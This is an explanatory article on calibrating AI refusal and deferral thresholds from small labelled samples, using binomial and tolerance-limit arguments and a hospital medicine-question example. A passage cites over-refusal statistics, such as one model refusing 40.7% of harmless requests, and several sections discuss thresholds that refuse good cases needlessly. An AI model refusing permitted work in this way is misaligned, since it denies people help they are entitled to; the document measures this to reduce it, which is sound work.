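# Setting refusal thresholds with statistical guarantees from a few dozen examples

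## What a refusal threshold is and what a guarantee on it says

A refusal threshold is a cut-off on a score that an AI system assigns to each case. The system answers when the score is above the cut-off, and otherwise declines or hands the case to a person. Researchers study such rules under the names selective prediction, abstention and deferral. Conventions differ on the score's direction, but here a higher score means more reason to answer.

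Much research concerns how well scores rank cases by how likely a system is to get them right. But Balaji (2026) points out in *Certified by Abstention* that anyone deploying a score needs a single cut-off and needs to know how often the answers above it are wrong. Choosing the cut-off and estimating that error rate require labelled cases, which are often scarce.

Suppose a hospital runs a language model that answers nurses' questions about medicines. A scoring program gives each draft answer a number. If the number is above the threshold, the nurse sees the answer at once; if not, the question goes to the pharmacist on duty. The hospital has frozen the model and the scoring program, so it only has to choose the threshold. Staff draw past questions at random from the log, and a senior pharmacist checks what the model would have replied to each. The pharmacist labels a case bad if the reply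 is wrong or the system should refuse the request, and good otherwise. At fifteen minutes a question, sixty labels take about two working days. These labelled cases, which nobody used to build the score, are the calibration set.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) had eleven small language models state a confidence with each answer. A model answered alone when its confidence was above a threshold and deferred to a human when it was below. Shen calibrated on 200 questions per task, several times as many as the hospital has. The procedure produced a guaranteed threshold for only three of 22 combinations of model and task when the limit on wrong answers among those given was 20%, and for none when the limit was 10%. Balaji used 67 to 158 calibration problems per model, a range chosen to match tasks where an expert must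 spend time on each label.

The hospital has to choose two numbers before it calibrates. The first is the error target, α, which is the highest error rate it will accept. Several error rates are possible, and the choice among them matters, but for now α limits the type I error, the share of bad cases that the system answers. The target applies to the true rate over the whole stream of bad cases from which the calibration cases came. The hospital sees only a sample of that stream, which may not be representative, so it also needs a failure allowance, δ. This is the probability it will tolerate that an unlucky calibration set yields a threshold whose true error rate is above α.

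### Why matching the observed error to the target fails

The obvious way to set the threshold is to move it until the observed error equals the target. Suppose the calibration set contains 50 bad cases and α is 10%, so the hospital can let five of them through. It sets the threshold at the sixth-highest score among the bad cases, the lowest threshold that leaves only five above it. The observed type I error is then 5 out of 50, which equals the 10% target.

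To see how often the true rate is also within 10%, the only mathematics needed is the binomial distribution. If each of $n$ independent cases has some property with probability $p$, the number $K$ of cases that have it follows

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With $n = 50$ and $p = 0.1$, the average count is 5, but a quarter of samples contain three or fewer, and about one in eight contain eight or more.

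Now imagine the ideal cut-off, the one that lets through precisely 10% of all the bad cases the hospital could ever meet. Nobody knows where it lies, but each bad case in the calibration set has a 10% chance of scoring above it, so the number that do is binomial with $n = 50$ and $p = 0.1$. The hospital's threshold, at the sixth-highest score, is too low whenever that sixth-highest score falls below the ideal cut-off, which happens when at most five of the 50 bad cases lie above the ideal. The chance of that is

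$$P(K\le 5)=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{50}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{50-k}\approx 0.62.$$

So a hospital that tunes its threshold this way misses its target in about 62% of calibration draws. By the same formula with $p = 0.2$, the true rate exceeds 20%, twice the target, in about 5% of draws.

The 62% failure rate is exact when scores vary continuously, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes for the general formula. If many cases share the same score, it becomes an upper limit. The 62% also depends on setting the threshold as low as the count allows. Raising the threshold to just under the fifth-highest score still lets five through and lowers the failure rate to about 43%, which is still too high for deployment.

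The rule leaves no margin for sampling error. A sample will look better than the population roughly half the time, and a threshold tuned to meet the target error rate on that sample will then exceed it in deployment. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with half the cases bad on average, and tuned a threshold on each to an observed type I error of at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five separate portions of the data, did no better. With larger samples the misses are smaller, but they still happen about half the time.

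### Average and high-confidence guarantees

A margin for luck can come in two strengths. Write $R$ for the true type I error of whatever threshold the procedure returns. $R$ varies from one calibration set to the next, because the threshold does. An average guarantee limits its mean over all the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn:

$$E[R]\le\alpha.$$

A high-confidence guarantee limits how often it is too large:

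$$P(R\le\alpha)\ge 1-\delta.$$

A new bad case is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in a ranking with the 50 calibration cases. If the threshold lets $j$ of those 50 through, the new case therefore gets through with probability $(j+1)/51$, which is the mean. The chance of a miss comes from the binomial sum above, stopped at $j$.

| Bad cases let through, of 50 | Mean true type I error | Chance that the true type I error exceeds 10% |
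|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.8% | 62% |
| 4 | 9.8% | 43% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 11% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 3% |
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.5% |

With α at 10%, the hospital can let four bad cases through under the average guarantee, but only one under the high-confidence guarantee with a δ of 5%. Allowing only one requires a stricter threshold, which also sends more good questions to the pharmacist. In the row for four, the threshold misses the target in 43% of draws. The procedure can still satisfy the average guarantee because the strict thresholds from other draws bring the mean back down.

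How much this matters depends on how often the operator calibrates. A company that sets separate thresholds at 300 hospitals, each on its own sample, can rely on the average, because some sites will have error rates above 10% and others below, and the overall rate will be close to 10%. A single hospital that calibrates once has only one threshold, and its error rate may be above 10%. Boman (2026) points out in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that the average guarantee applies to a predictor before it is calibrated. Once the calibration set is fixed, so is the true error rate, which is a draw from a known beta distribution (the binomial calculation in another form). *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise separates the mean of that distribution, which is all the average guarantee controls, from its tail, where the unlucky calibration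 sets fall.

With plenty of data, the error rate of a single calibrated model is usually close to the average across calibrations. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% target, the true error rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. They recommend about that many cases for most purposes. With a few dozen cases, the difference between the single model and the average is the main concern. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, also conclude that the average describes any single calibrated model poorly at such sizes. They work in aircraft engineering, where data for a particular region of an aircraft's surface are expensive and scarce.

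The average guarantee can still make sense for a one-off calibration. If harm is proportional to the number of wrong answers, a rational operator should want to limit the expected number, which the average guarantee does. This argument is weaker when 10% is a hard limit that someone is accountable for, or when a bad run does disproportionate damage. Most uses of a refusal threshold probably meet one of these conditions.

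The high-confidence guarantee is the stronger of the two, though it does not imply the average one at the same α. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, shows that a procedure with a high-confidence guarantee at α and δ has a mean error of at most α + δ − αδ. A procedure reaches this bound if its error is α in a fraction 1 − δ of calibration draws and it answers every bad case in the rest. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the bound is 14.5%. Thresholds set by counting bad cases have a much lower mean error, 3.9% in the table.

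The 1 − δ describes the procedure before the examples are drawn; afterwards, the hospital's threshold either meets the target or does not. Some procedures refuse everything when they find no acceptable threshold, and those draws count as successes because the system answers no bad cases. A certificate is a threshold that comes with a high-confidence guarantee. Balaji shows that if a procedure issues a certificate with probability $P_{\text{fire}}$, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as $\delta/P_{\text{fire}}$. At a δ of 5%, a procedure that issues a certificate in one draw out of twenty could be wrong every time it issues one and still meet its guarantee.

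Balaji's simulations, which limited the share of bad cases among the answers given, show this happening. The standard certificate failed in at most 0.3% of all calibration draws, but in one setting it failed in 69% of the draws in which it was issued. Most of the overshoots were small, with medians of 4% to 12% of the target in nearly all settings. An operator acts only on certificates that are issued, so it helps to find out how often one is likely to be issued before paying for labels. The hospital's rule of letting through at most one bad case in 50 does not have this problem, because it always returns a threshold when given 50 bad cases.

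### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees depend on an assumption about where the cases come from, usually that the calibration cases and the future cases are independent draws from one distribution. Independence means that knowing one case does not change the odds for another. Five questions from the same nurse about the same patient are not independent. If the model gets one wrong, it will probably get the others wrong too, so the five labels give little more information than one would. Balaji had the same problem with several attempted solutions to each mathematics problem, and used only one attempt per problem in each run.

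The average guarantee requires only that cases be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes cases as exchangeable if they are equally likely to have turned up in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a finite pile, such as sixty questions picked at random from last month's log. Exchangeability is why, in the symmetry argument above, a new bad case was equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks. The binomial calculation for the high-confidence guarantee assumes independence, but drawing without replacement makes a negligible difference when the log holds thousands of questions. If a pharmacist instead picks sixty memorable questions from the log, the sample satisfies neither condition.

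The score must also be final before anyone looks at the calibration labels. If the hospital trains the scoring program on the sixty labelled cases, or tries ten prompts and keeps the one that separates those cases best, the scores will look better on the calibration set than on fresh questions, and the binomial will no longer describe the counts. *ShiftGuard (2026)*, a study of image classifiers, states the full condition, which is that the model, the scores and the list of candidate thresholds must all be fixed before the labels are used. Some later adjustments are harmless. Shen rescaled the stated confidences using the same 200 labels that set the threshold, and the guarantee still held because the rescaling kept the cases in the same order, so every threshold on the new scale picked out the same cases as one on the old. Merging neighbouring scores according to their labels would not have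 been safe. For a similar reason, the calibration set cannot also serve as a test set. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, sets aside a separate labelled sample to measure how a finished rule behaves, but a hospital with sixty labels has few to spare.

Papers in this field call their guarantees distribution-free, meaning that they assume nothing about the shape of the scores' distribution. The scores need not follow a bell curve or be accurate probabilities, and nobody needs to know how the model works. The guarantee holds even if the scores are worthless. If the scoring program gave out random numbers, a threshold that let through 5% of the bad cases would also let through about 5% of the good ones, and the pharmacist would answer nearly everything. The guarantee also limits only the overall error rate, so the errors can be concentrated in one group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example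 of a method that meets a 90% guarantee by being right for everyone in a group making up 90% of the population and wrong for everyone else. In the hospital, the bad cases that get through could all be questions about children's doses.

A distribution-free guarantee still assumes that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If the hospital calibrates on questions from its adult wards and then opens the system to the children's ward, that is a distribution shift, and the 10% limit is no longer guaranteed.

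## Choosing which error to limit and collecting the examples

So far α has limited the type I error. An operator can limit other rates instead, and the choice determines which labelled cases count as evidence. Write $S$ for a case's score and $t$ for the threshold, so that the system answers when $S>t$. Then

$$\text{type I error}=P(S>t\mid\text{bad}),\qquad\text{selective error}=P(\text{bad}\mid S>t),$$

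$$\text{joint error}=P(\text{bad and }S>t),\qquad\text{false refusal rate}=P(S\le t\mid\text{good}).$$

Suppose 1,000 questions reach the hospital's system and 200 of them are bad.

| | Answered | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Good | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The type I error is the share of bad cases that the system answers, 20 out of 200, or 10%. The selective error is the share of answered cases that are bad, 20 out of 700, or 2.9%. The joint error is the share of all cases that are both bad and answered, 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The false refusal rate is the share of good cases that the system refuses, 120 out of 800, or 15%. Zwart points out that an operator can calculate any of these rates from one table of decisions against true labels. But a policy of "at most 5% errors" is incomplete unless it specifies which rate it limits.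 This threshold violates a 5% limit on the type I error but satisfies the same limit on the selective or joint error.

Two identities connect the rates:

$$\text{joint error}=\text{type I error}\times P(\text{bad})=\text{selective error}\times\text{answer rate}.$$

The joint error can therefore be small just because bad cases are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a system that answers everything has a joint error and a selective error of 0.1% each, but a type I error of 100%.

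The joint error can also be small because the system answers few questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding which of a model's answers to trivia questions to show. A filter on the model's own confidence showed answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. A separately trained selector showed answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Multiplying the two percentages for each method gives joint errors of 4.6% and 4.5%, so a limit on joint error would hardly distinguish the methods, although the selector showed more answers and a smaller share of them were wrong.

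Raising the threshold never increases the type I or joint error, because it only removes answers. It can increase the selective error. If a higher threshold refuses another 100 good cases and no more bad ones, 20 of the remaining 600 answers are bad, or 3.3%.

### Which error suits which task

For refusing harmful requests, the type I error is the natural one to limit. The number of harmful requests changes from week to week depending on who is attacking the system, and the selective and joint errors look good in a week with few attacks, however well or badly the system refuses them.

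A limit on the type I error does not restrict refusals of harmless requests, so the operator has to measure those separately. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 language models between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones. For a single score, moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, by amounts that depend on how well the score separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

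A threshold for withholding wrong answers can limit either the selective error or the joint error. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. The selective error is the chance that a prediction is wrong once the system has accepted it, which is what a patient who receives that prediction wants to know. The joint error is the chance that a case entering the system will end in an undetected mistake, before anyone knows whether the system will accept it. So a nurse reading an answer should care about the selective error, while a hospital that will tolerate at most 20 wrong answers per 1,000 questions should limit the joint error. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) limits the joint error, which it calls the hallucination rate.

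When reviewers' time is the main constraint, the operator should limit the false refusal rate. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails, analysts have about 500 to review each day. At 1.5% they have about 750. Limiting this rate uses the same calculation as limiting type I error, with good and bad cases swapped, so Bista and colleagues calibrated on legitimate emails alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer and a 1% target, a threshold tuned on validation data flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. The calibrated threshold flagged 0.8%, but it caught 87.5% of phishing and spam, compared with 93.8% for the tuned threshold.

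An operator who can assign a loss to each kind of mistake might prefer to minimise the total loss. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, weighing the loss from trusting a wrong output against the loss from having a person review a correct one. This gives a sensible threshold but no guaranteed limit on any error rate, and the loss from a wrong dose is hard to quantify. Another option is to limit errors among the answered cases within each class, which *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) does with two thresholds.

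The error rates also differ in which labels they use. Only bad cases provide evidence about the type I error, and only good cases about the false refusal rate. The selective error uses only cases above the threshold. The joint error uses labels for those same cases and the number of refused cases, which need no labels because a refusal cannot be a wrong answer.

The choice of error affects how the hospital can collect its cases. To limit the type I error, it could collect only bad cases, as long as they are a fair sample of the bad cases it will meet. Selective and joint errors depend on the proportion of bad cases, so limiting them requires a sample with the natural proportion, or a correction if that proportion later changes. Bad cases also become harder to find as models improve. Balaji's calibration sets contained only 6 to 24 wrong answers for six of the seven models.

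### Collecting the cases

The hospital should draw its cases at random from the traffic it expects the system to handle. Questions that pharmacists have already answered are easier to collect, but nurses probably phoned the pharmacy about the difficult ones. Bista and colleagues had a similar problem with legitimate emails. An email could be confirmed as legitimate because the system cleared it, an analyst reviewed it or a customer vouched for it, and each route selects a different kind of email. They matched the calibration and test sets on features such as whether an email had full headers, but matching helps only with the differences that someone has thought of.

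To keep the cases independent, the hospital should also take only one per user, or one per problem if the same problem recurs. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) likewise treats prompts, rather than the several answers to each, as the independent units. Drawing one observation at random from each group makes the sample exchangeable again, as *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) explains, but it discards much of the data and makes the result more variable. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) repeats the draw many times and averages the results, which makes them more reproducible but doubles the proven error limit from α to 2α.

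Taking one case per nurse gives a nurse who asks 200 questions a month the same weight as one who asks two. The guarantee then applies to the error rate on a question from a randomly chosen nurse, rather than on a randomly chosen question. The two rates will differ if heavy users ask harder questions.

The model version, prompt and sampling settings must all be final before labelling. In Bista and colleagues' procedure, any later update to the scorer requires a fresh calibration set. It is therefore worth improving the score first, and one easy way is to give it more distinct values. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, it used only 11 different values across the whole collection. A threshold can only fall between two of those values, so the operator may have to choose between one that is too loose and one that is much too strict.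 With GPT-4o, averaging three runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. The share of phishing and spam caught at the calibrated threshold rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

The hospital must also write down which error rate it will limit, and its values of α and δ, before anyone sees the labelled scores. Otherwise someone may notice that a slightly looser target would allow many more answers, and loosen it. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) warns that the standard guarantee no longer holds once the data have influenced the choice of target level. Balaji set targets relative to each model's error rate, but estimated that rate on separate training problems.

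Some methods allow the level to be chosen after the data are examined. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* uses confidence bands that hold for all levels at once. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that remain valid when the level depends on the data. With a few dozen cases, choosing the level beforehand is simpler.

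### The hospital's sixty cases

Suppose the hospital follows these rules, and the pharmacist marks 15 of the 60 cases bad and 45 good. No two cases have the same score. The highest-scoring bad case scores below 25 of the good cases, the second-highest below 30, and the third-highest below 34.

The system answers only cases that score strictly above the threshold, so a threshold placed at a bad case's score refuses that case. These are the observed rates for the three strictest thresholds of this kind:

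| Threshold at the score of | Good answered | Bad answered | Type I error | Selective error | Joint error | False refusal rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bad case | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 42% |
| Second-highest bad case | 30 | 1 | 6.7% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 33% | 52% |
| Third-highest bad case | 34 | 2 | 13.3% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 24% | 60% |

These are sample rates, not guarantees, and the columns are based on different numbers of cases. In the middle row, the type I error is calculated from 15 cases, the selective error from 31 and the joint error from all 60.

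### When the labels are wrong

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that about 5% of labels in real-world databases are incorrect. At that rate, sixty labels would contain three mistakes on average, and the chance of none would be under 5%. A careful pharmacist may do better, but the hospital should still expect some mistakes. Even one can matter a great deal when a single case sets the threshold.

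If the threshold is set at the score of the highest-scoring bad case, one labelling mistake can make the system refuse almost everything. If the pharmacist marks one of the 20 good cases below the threshold as bad, the threshold doesn't change. If the mislabelled case is one of the 25 good cases above it, the threshold rises to that case's score, and on average only 12 good cases remain above it. If the mislabelled case had the highest score of all, none remain.

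The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the pharmacist marks the highest-scoring bad case good. The threshold drops to what was the second-highest bad case, and the system answers more questions, which looks like good news. Let α be 20%, looser than the earlier 10% because there are only 15 bad cases, and let δ be 5%. With correct labels, the threshold is too low only if all 15 bad cases score below the ideal cut-off, which has probability $0.8^{15}\approx 3.5\%$. With the top case missing, it is too low whenever at most one of the 15 scores above the ideal cut-off:

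$$0.8^{15}+15\times 0.2\times 0.8^{14}\approx 16.7\%.$$

The hospital knows of only 14 bad cases, so it calculates $0.8^{14}\approx 4.4\%$ and concludes that it is within its 5% allowance.

The 16.7% applies if the pharmacist always overlooks the bad case with the highest score. If the pharmacist overlooked a bad case at random, the 14 remaining would still be a random sample of bad cases and 4.4% would be correct. But a bad case with a high score is often a wrong answer that looks right, which the pharmacist can also miss, so the most damaging mistakes may be among the most likely.

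Much of the research on labelling mistakes is more reassuring, largely because it studies random mistakes. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) concludes that noisy labels usually make conformal thresholds stricter than necessary, though adversarial noise can be an exception. *SCOPE* (2026), which sets thresholds for language models that judge which of two answers is better, flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels at random. The true error rate on the comparisons the systems answered stayed below the 10% target at every noise level, but at 20% noise many systems answered almost none.

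Yao and colleagues show how much random labelling mistakes can increase refusals of good cases under a type I limit. In their example, the scores of bad and good cases follow two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, and 15% of the cases marked bad are really good. A cut-off that appears to let through 5% of bad cases lets through only about 0.6%, and it refuses about 70% of good cases, compared with about 36% for a 5% cut-off set with correct labels. Their method can avoid some of these extra refusals if experts supply a cautious lower estimate of how many labels are wrong. Estimating this from the data instead broke the high-confidence guarantee, even when the estimates were right on average.

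This reassurance does not always hold, even in theory. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) proves that labelling mistakes can raise or lower the true error rate, depending on how the scores are distributed. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) also found that methods that ignore noise can be too strict or too loose with more than two classes.

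Automatic labelling tends to repeat the same kind of mistake. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied systems that turn questions into database queries. The usual check runs the query on one database and accepts it if the result matches the expected one, so a wrong query passes if it happens to return the right table. Thresholds calibrated on these labels to a joint error of 10% had joint errors of 20.0% and 17.2% for two models when database experts judged the answers. Terven and colleagues found the opposite mistake when they reviewed 150 responses that a program had graded by exact match with reference answers. They judged 40 of the responses marked wrong to be correct, and agreed with all 64 marked correct. They chose the 150 to cover different situations, so these counts do not estimate an overall error rate. A grader that is too lenient can let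 the system exceed its error limit, while one that is too strict makes it withhold answers it could have given.

The hospital should therefore define a bad case in writing before labelling, including how to label partly right answers. A second pharmacist could then label all sixty cases without seeing the scores or the first labels, which would take another two days. Checking only the 37 cases from the top of the list down to the third-highest bad case would take about nine hours. The check has to include the cases marked good. If the hospital re-examines only the bad cases that keep the threshold high, every correction will lower the threshold, and the hospital will never find a bad case that was wrongly marked good.

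## Tolerance limits: how many examples a threshold needs

With its labels checked, the hospital has the scores of 15 bad cases and needs a number that most future bad cases will score below. Factory inspectors have a similar problem when they measure a few dozen parts and want limits that will contain nearly all the parts the line ever makes. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, credits the question to Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, and the answer to the mathematician Samuel Wilks. In 1941 Wilks proved that values from the sorted sample can serve as the limits, and that we can calculate how much of the population they are likely to contain without knowing its distribution.

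A tolerance limit is a bound, calculated from a sample, that contains at least a stated share of the population with a stated confidence. The hospital's threshold is an upper tolerance limit on the scores of bad cases. If at least 90% of all bad cases score at or below it, the type I error is at most 10%. "Tolerance limit" is therefore an older name for a high-confidence guarantee, where the share is 1 − α and the confidence is 1 − δ.

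Mendizábal Sanz also describes a tolerance limit as a confidence limit on a quantile. With α at 10%, that quantile is the ideal cut-off from the earlier binomial calculation. The hospital can calculate a number that will be at or above this cut-off in 95% of samples.

Tolerance limits differ from two better-known intervals. A confidence interval for the mean gives a range for the average score of bad cases. It narrows to a point as the sample grows, and it makes a poor threshold because many bad cases score above the average. A prediction interval contains the next case's score with a stated probability, averaged over the samples one might have drawn, so it corresponds to the average guarantee.

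Proschan, in a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, used "tolerance interval" both for an interval that contains a given share of the population on average and for one that contains at least that share a stated fraction of the time. Here, "tolerance limit" means only the second kind. Hulsman lists several more names for that kind, including "probably approximately correct", which is common in machine learning.

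### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor simulation

Nuclear engineers made the method famous. If a reactor loses its cooling water, the metal cladding around the fuel heats up. The operator must show in advance that the cladding would stay below a legal temperature limit. Engineers simulate such accidents, but many of the inputs are uncertain and each run can take a lot of computing time.

As Mendizábal Sanz recounts, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began in 1989 to accept realistic simulations in place of deliberately pessimistic ones, provided the operator showed "with a high level of probability" that the limits would not be exceeded. A guide published the same year set that probability at 95% but gave no confidence level to account for sampling error. The German company GRS used Wilks's method to supply one. Its engineers drew the uncertain inputs at random, ran the simulation a fixed number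 of times and took the highest temperature as the tolerance limit. Most of the industry adopted the approach, and regulators then began to specify the confidence level as well.

The usual requirement is to cover 95% of the population with 95% confidence, which engineers write as 95/95. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that this takes as few as 59 runs. The laboratory's older method, which assumed a normal distribution, used 1,200 runs.

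An interval with both a lower and an upper limit needs 93 runs for the same 95/95 statement. A refusal threshold needs only the upper limit, because a bad case with a very low score does no harm.

The engineers have one advantage over the hospital, which is that a computer draws their inputs, so they know the sample is random, at least with respect to the input distributions they assumed. The hospital has to pick questions from its log at random.

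### Deriving the rule

Let $n$ be the number of bad cases in the calibration set, and sort their scores from lowest to highest:

$$S_{(1)}<S_{(2)}<\dots<S_{(n)}.$$

The $k$-th smallest score, $S_{(k)}$, is the $k$-th order statistic. The hospital must choose one of these scores as its threshold. For now, we assume scores vary continuously, so no two are equal.

The first step is to replace each score with its percentile. Let $F(s)$ be the share of all bad cases that score at or below $s$. The hospital doesn't know $F$, but 30% of bad cases are always in the bottom 30%, and the same goes for any other percentage. So the percentile $F(S)$ of a randomly drawn bad case with score $S$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

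The share of bad cases at or below the threshold, $F(S_{(k)})$, is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. It is at most $x$ exactly when at least $k$ of the $n$ numbers are at most $x$. Each number has probability $x$ of that, so the count is binomial:

$$P\big(F(S_{(k)})\le x\big)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}x^{j}(1-x)^{n-j}.$$

This formula defines the beta distribution Beta$(k,\,n+1-k)$. Its density is proportional to $x^{k-1}(1-x)^{n-k}$, because $k-1$ of the numbers must fall below $x$ and $n-k$ above it. The distribution's mean is $k/(n+1)$, which agrees with the earlier ranking argument.

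The threshold misses the target when less than $1-\alpha$ of the bad cases lie at or below it. Setting $x=1-\alpha$ gives the chance that at least $k$ of the $n$ calibration cases fall below the ideal cut-off, which means that at most $n-k$ lie above it. Write $K$ for the number above it. Each case lies above it with probability α, so the probability of a miss, $v(k)$, is

$$v(k)=P(K=0)+P(K=1)+\dots+P(K=n-k),$$

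where each term comes from the earlier binomial formula with $p=\alpha$.

Raising $k$ by one removes a term from the sum, so a higher threshold is less likely to miss. The hospital should take the smallest $k$ for which $v(k)\le\delta$, since any higher threshold would refuse more good cases than the guarantee requires. If even $v(n)$ is larger than $\delta$, none of the scores can serve as the threshold and the system has to refuse everything. Neyman–Pearson classification, a family of methods that limit one kind of error and then minimise the other, uses the same $v(k)$.

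The formula contains only $n$, α and δ, so the hospital can work out $k$ before it sees any scores. Before computers, engineers could read the answer from charts such as those in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948), which cover confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% and samples of up to 500.

### The minimum number of bad cases

The strictest threshold the rule can return is the highest bad score, $k=n$, for which only one term of the sum remains:

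$$v(n)=(1-\alpha)^{n}.$$

This threshold misses the target only if all $n$ bad cases happened to fall below the ideal cut-off. Requiring $(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta$ and taking logarithms gives the smallest usable sample:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)},\quad\text{rounded up.}$$

For α = 5% and δ = 5% the ratio is 58.4, hence the engineers' 59 runs.

A threshold at the second-highest score lets one calibration case through and needs a larger sample. Its chance of a miss has two terms:

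$$v(n-1)=(1-\alpha)^{n}+n\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^{n-1}.$$

With α at 10%, this comes to 5.2% for 45 bad cases and 4.8% for 46, so a δ of 5% requires at least 46. The table gives the minimum number of bad cases for several targets.

| Error target α | Highest score, δ = 10% | Highest score, δ = 5% | Highest score, δ = 1% | Second-highest score, δ = 5% | Third-highest score, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
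| 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 473 | 628 |

At a δ of 5%, the minimum is roughly 3/α bad cases, so halving the error target doubles it. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the minimum by only about half.

These counts include only bad cases, but the pharmacist also has to label good ones to find them. A quarter of the hospital's sample was bad, so the pharmacist has to check about four questions to find one bad case, which takes an hour at fifteen minutes a question. A 10% target therefore takes about 29 hours of a pharmacist's time, a 5% target 59 hours and a 1% target 299 hours. If only one question in twenty were bad, each bad case would take five hours to find.

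A threshold set from the minimum number of examples is valid, but usually much stricter than the target requires. Hallee and Metzroth tested the method on a normal distribution whose true 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 59 runs averaged about 2.31, which is 41% too high. The fourth-highest of 153 runs, which also satisfies 95/95, averaged 21% too high, and they recommended using it for their laboratory.

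Mendizábal Sanz points out that a regulator may welcome such caution because it adds a safety margin. A hospital has less reason to welcome it, since every good case that scores between the ideal cut-off and the actual threshold goes to the pharmacist unnecessarily.

More data don't reduce this waste smoothly. With α at 10% and δ at 5%, the rule returns the highest bad score for any sample of 29 to 45 bad cases. The highest score tends to rise as cases are added, which makes the threshold stricter. Between 29 and 45 cases, the average type I error falls from 3.3% to 2.2% and the chance of a miss falls from 4.7% to 0.9%, but the system refuses more good cases. At 46 the rule switches to the second-highest score, and the average type I error rises to 4.3%. The next switches come at 61 and 76. An operator with 40 bad cases who wants the system to answer more questions should therefore keep labelling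 until six more turn up. This is safe because the number of bad cases is fixed in advance. If the operator instead stopped when the threshold looked convenient, the guarantee might not hold, because the stopping point would depend on the same random variation in scores that δ is meant to account for.

### The hospital's fifteen bad cases

With 15 bad cases, the hospital is just above the minimum of 14 for a 20% target. The rule returns the highest bad score, which, as calculated earlier, misses that target in 3.5% of draws. The lowest target the same threshold can support at 95% confidence comes from solving $(1-\alpha)^{15}=0.05$:

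$$\alpha=1-0.05^{1/15}\approx 18.1\%.$$

The hospital can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the system will answer at most 18.1% of bad cases. It cannot claim a 10% limit with the same confidence, because the threshold would miss that target in about one calibration draw in five ($0.9^{15}$ is 20.6%). The calibration set has no higher score to use as a threshold, so the hospital would need 14 more bad cases to support the 10% limit.

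| Threshold at the score of | Good cases answered, of 45 | Highest type I error compatible with 95% confidence | Chance that the true type I error exceeds 20% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bad case | 25 | 18.1% | 3.5% | 21% |
| Second-highest bad case | 30 | 27.9% | 17% | 55% |
| Third-highest bad case | 34 | 36.3% | 40% | 82% |

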